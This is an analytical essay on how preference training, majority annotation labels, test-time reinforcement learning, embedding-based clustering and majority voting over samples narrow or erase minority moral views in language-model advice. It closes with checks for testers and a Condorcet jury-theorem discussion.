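π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

For answers of equal merit, this is the temperature formula with t = 1 ÷ (1 + α/β), applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. Typicality bias therefore acts like a lower temperature that training has built into the model. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, and a reference split of 80/20 becomes 94/6 although the raters saw no difference in merit. Zhang and colleagues point out that a perfect reward model and a perfect optimiser would not help, because the bias is in the ratings.

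For evidence, they analysed 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. According to Analytics Vidhya, raters chose the more typical answer 17–19% more often even when both were equally correct. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique* describes raters almost always picking the likelier answer, a much stronger effect that is hard to reconcile with those figures. Even the smaller effect is enough to narrow the answers, because training divides α by β, which is often well below 1.

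Comparing equally correct answers rules out the explanation that familiar answers win because they are more often right. Moral advice has no equivalent control, so we can only guess how large the bias is there. The bias seems likely to hurt positions expressed in unfamiliar terms, such as a strict religious rule against all lying, more than a secular argument for tact.

The formula also suggests a test for anyone who has both the reference model and the trained one. They could measure the odds between two positions in each model, over many moral questions, and plot the log odds in the trained model against the log odds in the reference model. Under the formula, the raters' judgement of merit moves points up or down, while typicality bias makes the slope steeper than 1. A slope above 1 on questions where raters see equal merit in both positions would suggest that training is amplifying whatever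 was already common. The plot would give a rough indication at best, because real training rarely reaches the optimum.

### Majority labels that erase dissent before training

RLHF can take account of a 70/30 split only if the data still contain it. Annotators, the people who label training examples, often disagree, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes majority voting as the most common way to settle the final label. One of the paper's sources is AfriHate, a collection of social media posts in African languages. Three or four annotators marked each post as abuse, hate or neutral, and AfriHate's creators gave it the label chosen by two of three or three of four. In five of the languages, they resolved two-against-two ties in favour of "hate".

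Suppose 30% of annotators would reject the usual label on a certain kind of example. If developers keep every label, dissent makes up 30% of the data. If they keep only the majority label from three randomly chosen annotators per example, dissent makes up about 22%, and with five, about 16%. Adding annotators shrinks the minority's share further, even when the aim is better quality control.

Merging distorts comparisons between answers even more. If 70 raters out of 100 prefer the merciful lie and the developer records only that the lie won, the reward model learns from what looks like a unanimous verdict. No finite gap between the scores is then large enough to fit the data perfectly. Preference matching can't repair this, because it would match the recorded unanimity instead of the 70–30 split. Merging can hide a lot of disagreement. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 37% and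 23% from two well-known rating projects with trained labellers.

Belay and colleagues tested an alternative on 40 datasets in 18 languages. They grouped annotators whose labels tended to agree, took a majority label within each group, and trained models to predict all the groups' labels. These models classified text better than models trained on the overall majority or on each annotator separately. However, they were scored against the overall majority labels, so the gain shows that information about dissent helps to predict the majority, not that minority judgements survive. The tasks were classifying sentiment, emotion and hate speech. Labelling hate speech involves moral judgement, but it is very different from advising a family.

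Annotators do not always record their dissent. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation published between 2020 and 2025. It found that poorly paid workers often give the answer they think the client wants, because an unusual answer can cost them money. It also describes a shift from writing labels to checking labels that a model proposes, and reports that checkers tend to confirm any plausible suggestion. If the model has already lost a minority view, its suggestions will carry that loss into the next model's training data. Other studies in the review found that annotators flag hate speech more readily when it targets their own racial group, so a majority label may overrule the people who know the harm most directly.

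### Training a model on its own majority

Majority-of-samples selection leaves the model unchanged, so a tester can draw more samples and find the discarded views again. Test-time reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure, which uses questions without known answers:

1. Draw many samples for a question, typically 64.
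2. Treat the most common final answer as correct.
3. Give each sample a reward of 1 if it agrees with that answer and 0 if it does not.
4. Adjust the model to earn more reward, then repeat with the adjusted model.

For the twenty samples on the divorce, for example, if β is 1 and each round's model is the reference for the next, the RLHF formula implies that every round multiplies the odds of the leading answer by e, or about 2.7.

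| Round | Lie to him | Change the subject | Tell him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 1 | 69% | 20% | 11% |
| 3 | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Real training takes much smaller steps, but the direction is the same. Nothing in the loop checks whether the leading answer deserved to lead.

Experiments in mathematics show how far this narrowing can go. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the inventors of self-consistency, followed a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, as it trained on 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. The average share of samples giving the most common answer rose steadily until it approached 100%, while accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. Because accuracy had so little room to fall, the near-unanimity on wrong answers is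 the more informative result. All four training methods they compared collapsed with this model on these problems.

The method often works with more capable models. Standard test-time reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all six of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, including from 43.1% to 52.7% on AMC, a set of competition problems. But it reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9% on the mathematics questions of a knowledge test. Wang and colleagues prove that, for questions with two possible answers, drawing more samples makes the majority answer more stable but cannot correct it where the model favours the wrong one. They add that there is generally no way to tell a wrong majority from a right one without outside information.

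Average accuracy can rise while good minority answers disappear. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while training three models. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems, all of which the model could solve at first, and the model learned only 0.7% from scratch. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at 53.8% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test set, although its overall score held steady or rose slightly. On the problems the models ended up getting wrong, the correct answer had at first won about 58% of the votes, but by the last third of training it almost never won, and it seldom recovered. The strongest model, Qwen3-4B, got worse at only 0.8% of the MATH-500 problems.

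Lin and colleagues' remedy includes a small reward for minority answers while the vote is still unstable. An answer qualifies only if at least about a quarter of the samples give it, so the advice to tell the father, at 20%, would usually not qualify. Liao and colleagues give extra votes to samples whose calculations pass a check in Python code. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) removes the direct training signal from the final answer, so that the model has to improve its reasoning instead of learning to repeat a conclusion.

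None of these experiments used moral questions, so their relevance here is an inference. The training loop requires only a way to decide which answers match, so it would strengthen a common moral verdict just as it strengthens a common number. The damage would be harder to detect. In mathematics, someone can compare the answers with a key and see that a unanimous model is wrong. A contested moral question has no key, and running Python code can't check the answer either, so the same unanimity could look like well-founded confidence.

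### Evidence that training does not always narrow answers

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and people often blame it for bland answers. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, using a 2024 political survey from Taiwan. They gave three open models a respondent's background and answers to 28 questions, and asked the models to predict the same person's answers to 14 others. They repeated the test after disabling the internal feature that drives refusals. To measure variety, they divided the spread of the predictions by the spread of the real answers, so a score of 1 means the predictions varied as much as the real answers.

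| Model | With safety training | With refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gemma3 27B | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Disabling refusals increased variety in one model and reduced it in the other two. This is good evidence against a general rule that safety training narrows opinion. It is weaker evidence about RLHF as a whole, because disabling refusals leaves most post-training in place and may damage the model in other ways. A conventional statistical model trained on the survey scored 0.72, which suggests that part of the narrowness comes from predicting individuals with limited information. These results also describe variety across different respondents, whereas a majority vote depends on how much a model's answers to the same question vary.

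A second challenge is that narrowing may not be built into language models. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two answers to the same question match, then divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do. On three large opinion surveys, three of four small instruction-tuned models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough further training on people's answers, all four came close to 1. On programming tasks, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 before further training, so some models gave more varied answers than human programmers did.

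Ordinary training on examples can therefore restore variety if the examples come from the population the model should resemble and preserve its disagreements. Even at a ratio of 1, the model may give views in the wrong proportions. Two answers from a model that splits 30/70 on a question match as often as two answers from a population that splits 70/30, but a majority vote over the model's samples would pick the side that is less popular in the population.

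The stage at which narrowing happens also varies. Jang and colleagues found that OLMo-2 moved further from its target proportions at each stage of post-training. Skobelev and colleagues cite research in which some model families lost most of their variety while learning from example answers, and others while learning from preferences. Another study they cite found that RLHF made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on the variety of answers to general instructions. So a tester who finds a moral view missing from the samples can't assume that RLHF removed it. If the developer has released the intermediate versions, the tester can put the same question to each one to see when the view became rare.

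## Grouping answers by meaning

Even if the samples still contain several views after training, a system has to decide which answers express the same view before it can count votes. This is easy in arithmetic, where one "18" matches another. But twenty replies about a dying father and a divorce won't match word for word, so a program has to estimate which ones agree, and the method it uses can change which view gets the most votes.

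### How a program sorts free text

Ahmed and Elafifi call their method semantic cluster voting. It has five steps:

1. Turn each answer into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. A separate model called a sentence encoder does this, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, known as embeddings. The program scales every vector to length 1.
2. Measure the distance between every two answers as 1 − eᵢ · eⱼ. The product eᵢ · eⱼ is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.
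3. Merge the nearest answers. Each answer starts as its own group. The program joins the two closest groups, then the next two, until one group remains, and records the distance at which each merge happened. The distance between two groups is the average over all pairs with one member in each.
4. Choose a cut. The program keeps the merges that happened at distances below the cut and undoes the rest.
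5. Return the most central member of the largest group, which is the answer with the highest total similarity to the others in it.

The fourth step determines how many views there appear to be, and researchers rely on rules of thumb for it. Ahmed and Elafifi put the merge distances in order, find the biggest jump from one to the next, and cut halfway across it. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, instead keep the number of groups that has the best average silhouette score. For a single answer, the score is

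s = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group.

Both rules normally produce at least two groups, because the biggest jump always lies below the final merge and the silhouette score needs a second group for comparison. A group containing a single answer may therefore be a product of the rule rather than a minority view. For example, the largest-cluster share of 0.98 for "Should I buy a horse?" is consistent with 63 of 64 answers falling in one group.

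### The same twenty answers, two winners

Suppose the system draws a new set of twenty answers to the question about the father. The figures are again invented.

| Advice | Reason given | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Tell him | Honesty: his child owes him the truth | 8 |
| Lie to him | Compassion: it would be unkind to give a dying man this news | 7 |
| Lie to him | Welfare: the distress could worsen his sleep, his pain and his last weeks | 5 |

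If the system groups the answers by reason, honesty wins with 8 answers, against 7 and 5 for the other two reasons, and the user reads that they should tell him. If it groups the same answers by verdict, lying wins 12 to 8 under the same voting rule, and the user reads that they may lie.

An embedding combines verdict, reason and style in one distance, so the cutoff can determine this choice without anyone intending it. For example, answers with the same reason might merge at distances up to 0.06, while the two kinds of lie are 0.12 apart on average and the honest answers are 0.20 from both.

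| Cut | Group sizes | Advice returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8, 7 and 5 | Tell him |
| 0.16 | 12 and 8 | Lie to him |
| 0.25 | 20 | That of the most central answer |

The biggest-jump rule would set the cut at 0.16, because the jump from 0.12 to 0.20 is larger than the jump from 0.06 to 0.12. Increasing the distance between the two kinds of lie by just 0.02, to 0.14, would reverse the advice the user reads, because the biggest jump would then be from 0.06 to 0.14 and the cut would fall at 0.10.

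Ontalvilla and colleagues found something similar in mathematics when they grouped solutions to the MATH-500 problems, once by full text and once by final answer alone. Grouping by final answer was nearly as accurate as ordinary majority voting. Grouping by full text did consistently worse, apparently because the vectors also reflect a solution's reasoning and wording.

In mathematics, the final answer is the part to compare. In ethics, the part to compare depends on what the user needs. Someone who has to decide what to say at the bedside tonight needs answers grouped by verdict, while someone who wants to think the matter through needs different reasons kept separate. There is also no natural way to divide up reasons. One reader might treat compassion and welfare as a single concern for the father, and another might split honesty into a duty not to deceive and the father's right to know.

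### Opposite verdicts in similar words

Embeddings are good at detecting a shared topic but much worse at detecting contradictions. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) paired correct answers to factual questions with versions that changed only the key fact, for example from Paris to Madrid. A general-purpose encoder gave these contradictory answers an average similarity of 0.91 across 1,000 pairs.

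That is a distance of 0.09. When Ahmed and Elafifi tried a fixed cut, they set it at 0.15. Distances from different encoders are not strictly comparable, but a cut of that size could easily merge "You should tell him" with "You should not tell him". The merged group might then win by a wide margin even though its answers disagree, and the user would get whichever verdict the most central answer contained.

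A shared cautious template makes this worse. As a rough model, let a be the share of each vector's squared length that comes from the template, and let s be the similarity of what remains. The similarity of two whole answers is then

similarity = a + (1 − a) × s

If the expressions of sympathy and the reminders that only the user can decide make up 90% of each answer's vector, two answers with unrelated conclusions (s = 0) still have a similarity of 0.90.

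An encoder's length limit can exclude the conclusion of a long answer. Ahmed and Elafifi's main encoder processes at most 384 tokens, so it truncated 42% of the Llama model's open-ended answers and 46% of the Gemma model's. A verdict after the cutoff could not affect how the answer was grouped. The researchers repeated the selection with an encoder that handles longer texts, and the quality scores changed by only 0.06 points on average. But the selected answer could give different advice and still receive a similar quality score.

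Some researchers have tried to make the comparison depend on the question. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) joins the question to each answer before encoding it, which helps with very short answers. To train a new encoder, Hoche and colleagues sampled many answers to factual questions, had a language model mark each one right or wrong, and taught the encoder to place right answers near one another and wrong ones farther away. The encoder improved existing methods of spotting unreliable answers in 120 of 126 comparisons. Their method relies, however, on all correct answers to a question meaning the same thing. On a contested moral question, two defensible answers can contradict each other, so a similar encoder would need examples that people had sorted by view.

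### Word overlap and repeated halving

*ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) compares the words of the answers directly, without an encoder. For each pair of answers, it divides the number of distinct words that appear in both by the number that appear in either. It does the same for two-word and three-word sequences and adds the three fractions, so identical answers score 3. The table compares two sentences with "You should tell him the truth about the divorce."

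| Second sentence | Advice | Words | Two-word sequences | Three-word sequences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You should not tell him the truth about the divorce. | Opposite | 8/9 | 7/10 | 5/10 | 2.09 |
| He deserves an honest answer from his own child. | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choi and Li acknowledge that their measure can miss a valid paraphrase. The high score for the opposite verdict is at least as serious a problem for moral advice. Real answers are longer than these sentences and would rarely produce such extreme scores, but a single "not" still has little effect on the total.

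ModeX treats the scores as the strengths of links in a network. It splits the network in two in a way that breaks few strong links, keeps the half with more answers, and repeats. It stops when a split would break too many links, which it measures by conductance:

conductance = weight of links between the halves ÷ total link weight of the less connected half

At a conductance of 0.8 or more, the splitting ends, and ModeX returns the answer with the strongest links to the others that remain.

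This procedure doesn't always find the largest group. If the first split of the twenty answers follows the verdict, ModeX keeps the 12 lies and drops the 8 honest answers. Even if all the lies overlapped equally, separating the 7 compassionate ones from the other 5 would have a conductance of only about 0.64 (35 ÷ 55), so ModeX could split again and keep the 7. The user would then get an answer from a group of 7, although the honest answers formed a group of 8.

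ModeX works well on the tasks it was built for. With 16 samples, it raised a Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 71% to 78%. Like self-consistency, it treats outliers as likely mistakes. A rare moral view is not necessarily a mistake, but the assumption has support in mathematics, where Ontalvilla and colleagues found that choosing the answer farthest from the centre of the samples lowered accuracy by up to nearly 20 points.

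They also found that returning the answer nearest to the overall centre, with no grouping, did almost as well as their full method. One explanation they suggest is that answers to open-ended questions thin out gradually around a centre instead of forming separate groups. If moral answers do the same, any way of dividing them into groups is partly arbitrary.

Choi and Li also offer a faster version, ModeX-Lite, which discards the less typical answers every 100 tokens while the model is still writing them. On a moral question, this would remove minority views and prevent anyone from checking later what was removed, because the discarded answers would never be finished. If all the answers open with similar remarks, the first rounds of pruning would depend more on those remarks than on any verdict.

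### Testing whether two answers imply each other

A third method groups two answers only if each entails the other, meaning that anyone who accepts one must also accept the other. *Propaganda AI* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to test for this. The program takes the first ungrouped answer, compares it with each later answer in both directions, groups it with those that pass, and then moves to the next ungrouped answer. Twenty answers form 190 pairs and may require up to 380 tests, whereas an encoder processes only the twenty answers.

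Entailment handles negation better than the other methods because "tell him" does not imply "do not tell him". It typically errs by separating answers that agree. Hoche and colleagues gave an entailment model pairs of correct answers with the same meaning but very different lengths, and it scored them at only 0.29 on average. In an example from *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024), two answers list the same traits of mammals, but one adds "like humans and dogs". The shorter answer does not imply that detail, so the pair fails the test.

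This strictness can make a common view lose. The eight honest answers might each mention something different, such as a hospice chaplain, a sister who already knows, or the father's own habit of plain speaking. A strict test could split them into groups of 3, 2, 2 and 1. If the seven compassionate lies are short and alike, they would stay in one group, which would be the largest and so win.

Looser rules have the opposite effect. *HEDGE* (2025) groups answers to questions about images. It links any two answers whose similarity reaches a threshold, then puts all answers connected by a chain of links into one group. Advice to change the subject resembles both the honest answers and the lies, so a few such replies could join the whole set into one group. The entailment version of *HEDGE* has a filter against merging contradictory answers. *HEDGE* also automatically sets its similarity threshold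 to whatever best separates true answers from false ones, which requires knowing which answers are true.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared the groups produced by entailment tests and an embedding method with groups made by a human rater. No method was best on every measure. Scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.89, where 1 means a perfect match, so changing the method would not by itself solve the problem.

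### The Artificial Hivemind and its reanalysis

Embedding similarity is also the main evidence for the broader claim that language models repeat themselves and one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot. For 100 of these questions, they sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models at temperature 1.0. In 79% of model-question pairs, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models.

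Their best-known example is the request "Write a metaphor about time". When they reduced the vectors to two dimensions and plotted them, the answers from all 25 models seemed to form two clusters, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. In the original study, Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between answers to different questions, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two answers to the same question share a topic, a vocabulary and usually a format, even when they say different things. Jiang and colleagues call their reference a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

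Schaeffer and colleagues therefore took answers from 43 of the original study's models and looked at pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. They found that 20% of these pairs had a similarity above the 0.8 threshold when Claude Fable 5 labelled the idea in each answer, and 32% did when a clustering program separated the ideas.

They also tested how well similarity indicates a shared idea. When they compared a pair of answers that shared an idea with a pair that didn't, the pair that shared an idea was more similar about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A cutoff on embedding similarity therefore gives a tester some information about which views are present, but not enough to rely on.

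The two-cluster result did not replicate on 15 mostly newer models and 12 metaphor topics. A two-dimensional plot kept only 25–41% of the variation in the vectors, and one clustering method found 22 to 41 clusters per topic. Another method, HDBSCAN, gave very different counts depending on the minimum cluster size. Because each topic had 750 answers, that minimum also sets how common a view must be to get its own cluster.

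| Minimum group size | Share of the 750 answers | Median number of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 32.5 |
| 15 | 2% | 11.5 |
| 30 | 4% | 6 |
| 50 | 6.7% | 4 |

At the coarsest of these settings, a view found in 6% of the answers cannot have its own cluster. The program either merges those answers into a neighbouring cluster or leaves them out as noise.

Different wordings of one metaphor can form separate clusters, so the number of clusters can exceed the number of ideas. To count ideas, Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 read the 750 metaphors about time and list every comparison in each. There were 37 different comparisons, most of them rare. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, the sculptor in 18.4% and the weaver in 13.6%. These percentages add up to more than 100 because 132 answers offered several metaphors. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in those answers.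 The river appeared in 85.1% of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor. In the 43-model set from the original study, the river appeared in 90.2% of the answers and the weaver in 3.3%.

Majority selection works badly when one idea dominates and many others appear only rarely. A vote across all 617 single-metaphor answers would return a river and discard the other 92. The lists are also hard to group. A method that puts each answer in one group has to file a list of five metaphors under one of them or treat the list as its own type, and either way the count misses most of what the answer contains.

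The reanalysis supports part of the original finding. It confirms that answers concentrate on one idea, and its newer models had an average same-model similarity of 0.805 on the metaphor topics, in line with the first study. The original pairs also exceeded 0.8 similarity two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so a shared question does not explain all the resemblance. However, the reanalysis does not support the description of two clusters. One version of the paper by Jiang and colleagues more cautiously describes "two visually prominent regions" in the plot.

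Neither study compared the models with people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 23 open models with answers written by volunteers, using 390 prompts in 13 languages and about three volunteer answers per prompt. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. Comparing the second and third figures is fairer, since one person asked fifty times might also repeat themselves. Models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque.

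The same-model result held with two other encoders and with a simple count of shared four-character sequences. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, but trimming every text to 500 characters barely changed the result. Davey and colleagues do not separate ideas from style, so part of the gap could be a difference in phrasing if models share a polished assistant's tone and volunteers do not. Neither that study's prompts nor the time metaphors were chosen to elicit moral disagreement, so the results show that models tend to converge but not how many moral views they lose.

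### Checks for a tester

The simplest safeguard is to record each answer's verdict and reasons separately before grouping the answers. A second model can do this, much as Huang's recording models noted the course chosen in each answer. The tester can then count the verdicts, the reasons and the combinations of the two. An answer that sets out several positions should get a label for each.

A tester who still wants to use embeddings should group the answers at several cuts and note the winning advice at each. For the twenty invented answers, it would be "tell him" at 0.10 and "lie to him" at 0.16. If the winning advice changes with the cut, the tester has no stable majority to report.

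People should also label some of the answers, or all of them if there are only twenty. In a larger test, a random sample would mostly contain the common view, so the tester should add answers from every small group and pairs whose distance is close to the cutoff. For each pair, the readers decide whether the two answers give the same advice and whether they give the same reason. The tester can then count the pairs that the grouping merged but the readers would separate, and the reverse. If two readers label the pairs independently, the tester can also measure how often people disagree.

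Relabeling by another language model is a weaker check. Schaeffer and colleagues had a second instance of Claude Fable 5 label 100 answers from each of their two sets without seeing the first labels. Counting synonyms as matches, its main label matched one of the first labels for all 100 answers in one set and 96 in the other. This shows the labels are repeatable, but two instances of one model may make the same mistakes.

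Finally, the tester should publish the size of every group, including groups of one, with a full answer from each. A person has to read the smallest groups, because a rare answer may be nonsense. Davey and colleagues found that some very small models looked unusually varied in Japanese and Basque because their text had become incoherent. For the twenty answers about the divorce, one line would be enough to report the group sizes: lie to him, 12 (compassion 7, welfare 5); tell him, 8 (honesty 8).

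## Choosing one answer by vote: when majority rule is justified and when it is not

Once a system has grouped its samples, it returns an answer from the largest group. When the samples differ, this makes the leading view more common in the replies users read and every other view rarer. The vote changes little when the samples already express mostly one view, as they often do.

### How much a vote magnifies a lead

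Suppose a model's answers to a moral question divide between two views, and the system draws 25 independent samples. A view with share p wins if it appears in at least 13 of them:

P(wins) = Σ C(25, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 13 to 25

Here C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of 25. A view with a 40% share wins about 15% of these votes, and a view with a 30% share wins about 1.7%. If the system returned a single sample instead, users would read these views 40% and 30% of the time.

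| Share of the view | One sample | Vote over 5 | Vote over 25 | Vote over 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 41% | 31% | 16% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 1.7% | under 0.1% |

If a model gives one of two opposing views in 40% of its samples, about 400 of 1,000 people who ask the same question would read that view when each receives a single sample. About 154 would read it if each instead received the majority answer from a separate set of 25 samples. With two views, voting over 25 samples has roughly the same effect as sampling whole answers at a temperature between 0.2 and 0.25.

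With enough samples, the system only ever returns the model's most likely answer. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) contains a proof that covers any number of competing answers. If there are m possible answers and the most common one leads its nearest rival by γ, a vote over K samples returns it with a probability of at least

1 − (m − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2)

The first set of answers about the dying father split 45%, 35% and 20%, so γ is 0.10. The formula guarantees the merciful lie a 99% chance of winning with about 1,060 samples, though in practice fewer than half as many are enough. The proof holds whether or not the leading answer is right.

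In the ethics statement of their paper on semantic cluster voting, Ahmed and Elafifi warn that where reasonable people differ, the method systematically discards the minority view "without any signal that a choice was made". They had less reason for immediate concern about their own tuned models, because those models' samples hardly varied. But they point out that training narrows the answers, the vote narrows them further, and the user sees neither step.

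### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting majorities uses the same arithmetic. The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published it in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. It assumes that:

- one of two options is correct, however the vote turns out;
- every voter has the same chance of choosing correctly, and that chance is above one half;
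- the voters are right or wrong independently of one another.

Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is correct rises with each pair of voters added and approaches certainty. With 25 voters, the majority is right 85% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only 15% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. In the latter case, adding voters makes the majority even less likely to be right.

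Jurors' errors may not be independent even if the jurors never speak to each other, because they may have heard the same lying witness, learned the same concepts or sat in the same overheated room. Samples from one model have far more in common, since they all depend on the same training text, raters and question wording.

Once all of those influences are fixed, the draws are independent, because they differ only by chance. But fixing the influences also fixes whether the model tends to answer this particular question correctly, and nothing ensures that it does. Dietrich (2008) argued more generally that no single way of understanding the probabilities justifies assuming both that voters are competent and that they are independent.

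A more recent version of the theorem allows for voters being misled. It assumes only that, for any given amount, voters lean the right way by that amount more often than they lean the wrong way by it. Majority votes in larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy can't exceed the share of questions on which voters lean the right way, plus half the share on which they lean neither way.

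For example, suppose the right answer makes up 70% of a model's samples on 80 questions out of 100, and 30% on the other 20. A single sample is right 62% of the time. A vote over 25 samples is right 79% of the time, and no number of samples can raise this above 80%. Applying Condorcet's original theorem to the 62% would wrongly predict 89% accuracy from 25 samples and near certainty from a thousand. Voting still raises accuracy by 17 points here, which is why it helps in mathematics. But on the 20 questions where the model is usually wrong, voting cuts the right answer's chance of reaching the user from 30% to 1.7%.

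Experiments confirm that a model's errors cluster. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning, drawing eight samples per question in each mode on five sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same question matched in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13. On the MATH-500 problems, that chance rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model.

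Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the overall benefit from voting changed little. Althoubi tried giving more weight to samples in which the model seemed more confident, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and question set reliably beat a plain majority.

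In the extreme case, every sample makes the same mistake. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error, defined strictly as a wrong answer at temperature 0 that all 15 random samples match in meaning. According to Althoubi, a common method that detects errors by how much the samples vary did worse than chance on these cases. Althoubi also cites a study in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of hard science questions even though more than 80% of its samples agreed, but the figure is uncertain because the study's record-keeping was loose.

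### Whether a moral question meets the conditions

Condorcet's theorem applies only if there is a correct answer, and philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have one. Moral realists hold that they do, and that the answer does not depend on what anyone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theorem does not require realism, since a standard that a society constructed before the vote would be enough. But if honesty and compassion cannot be measured against each other, telling the father and sparing him may both be acceptable, and then there is no single correct answer for a vote to identify.

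The realist can fairly reply that some questions people present as dilemmas have right answers. If a man asks whether he may take money from his confused father's account because he will inherit it anyway, the answer is no, and a system that suppresses the one yes in ten samples helps him. The realist can add that the question about the divorce may also have a right answer that nobody has yet established, as an unsolved problem in physics does, and that disagreement alone does not show otherwise.

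Even if the realist is right, the vote helps only if the model gives the correct answer more often than any other. How often it gives each answer depends on training, and the previous sections described several influences on this that have nothing to do with moral insight, such as raters' taste for familiar text. A good record on settled moral questions would be some evidence that the model favours correct answers. But a model that is usually right can still be mostly wrong within a narrow class of confusing cases, and contested dilemmas are likely to belong to such a class. A wrong result is also worse for the realist than for the pluralist, because if the minority view is the true one, the vote discards the truth and keeps a mistake, whereas for a pluralist it may discard one acceptable answer and keep another.

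Even if moral realism is true, a false moral view can still be useful to the user. A person deciding what to say to a dying parent may reason better after reading a careful argument for a position they end up rejecting.

A user could still make good use of a majority if they knew its size. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right when one side leads by d votes and each vote is right with probability p:

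P(majority correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

If each member of a 14-member panel is independently right with probability p = 0.7, the panel's vote is right 93.8% of the time overall. It is right only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split, and more than 99.99% of the time after a unanimous vote. Choosing the majority of a model's samples hides the count, so the user cannot tell these cases apart. The count matters more on a moral question, where nobody knows p, because an 8–6 split suggests that p is close to one half, and the closer it is, the less reliable the majority's verdict.

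### The case for voting

Voting filters out careless answers. Suppose one sample in ten misreads the question, perhaps by assuming that the father is getting divorced. With single sampling, one user in ten receives that answer, but after a vote over 25 samples almost nobody does. Gains in mathematics show that this filtering works when mistakes are spread across many different wrong answers. In moral advice, how often an answer appears is a poor guide to how carefully it was reasoned. Voting also removes a strict religious argument against all lying that appears in 10% of samples, however well reasoned it is. A system could instead check each sample for misreadings and contradictions, discard the failures, and only then decide how to treat the remaining views.

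A vote also treats users alike. Two sisters who send the same question will probably get the same advice, whereas with single samples one might hear "lie to him" and the other "tell him" for no reason either could accept. This merit holds only while the wording stays the same. Libert and colleagues found that a paraphrase can reverse a model's choice, so a sister who phrases the question differently may get the opposite advice. Even when both sisters get the same one-sided answer, it favors one view over the others. An answer that set out the main positions would treat the sisters alike without favoring one view.

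Developers value predictability because it lets them read and test an answer before millions of people see it. Votes are more predictable than single samples, but they are least predictable on the questions that divide the model most evenly. A view with a 45% share of the model's answers still wins 31% of the time in a vote over 25 samples, so nearly a third of repeated votes would give different advice from the rest. Drawing hundreds of samples would make the result consistent, but it would do so by consistently favoring the view with a slight lead, and that lead may be meaningless.

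Sampling one answer at random preserves minority views across all users, as distributional pluralism requires. But defenders of voting are right that each user, including the person at the bedside, still sees only one view.

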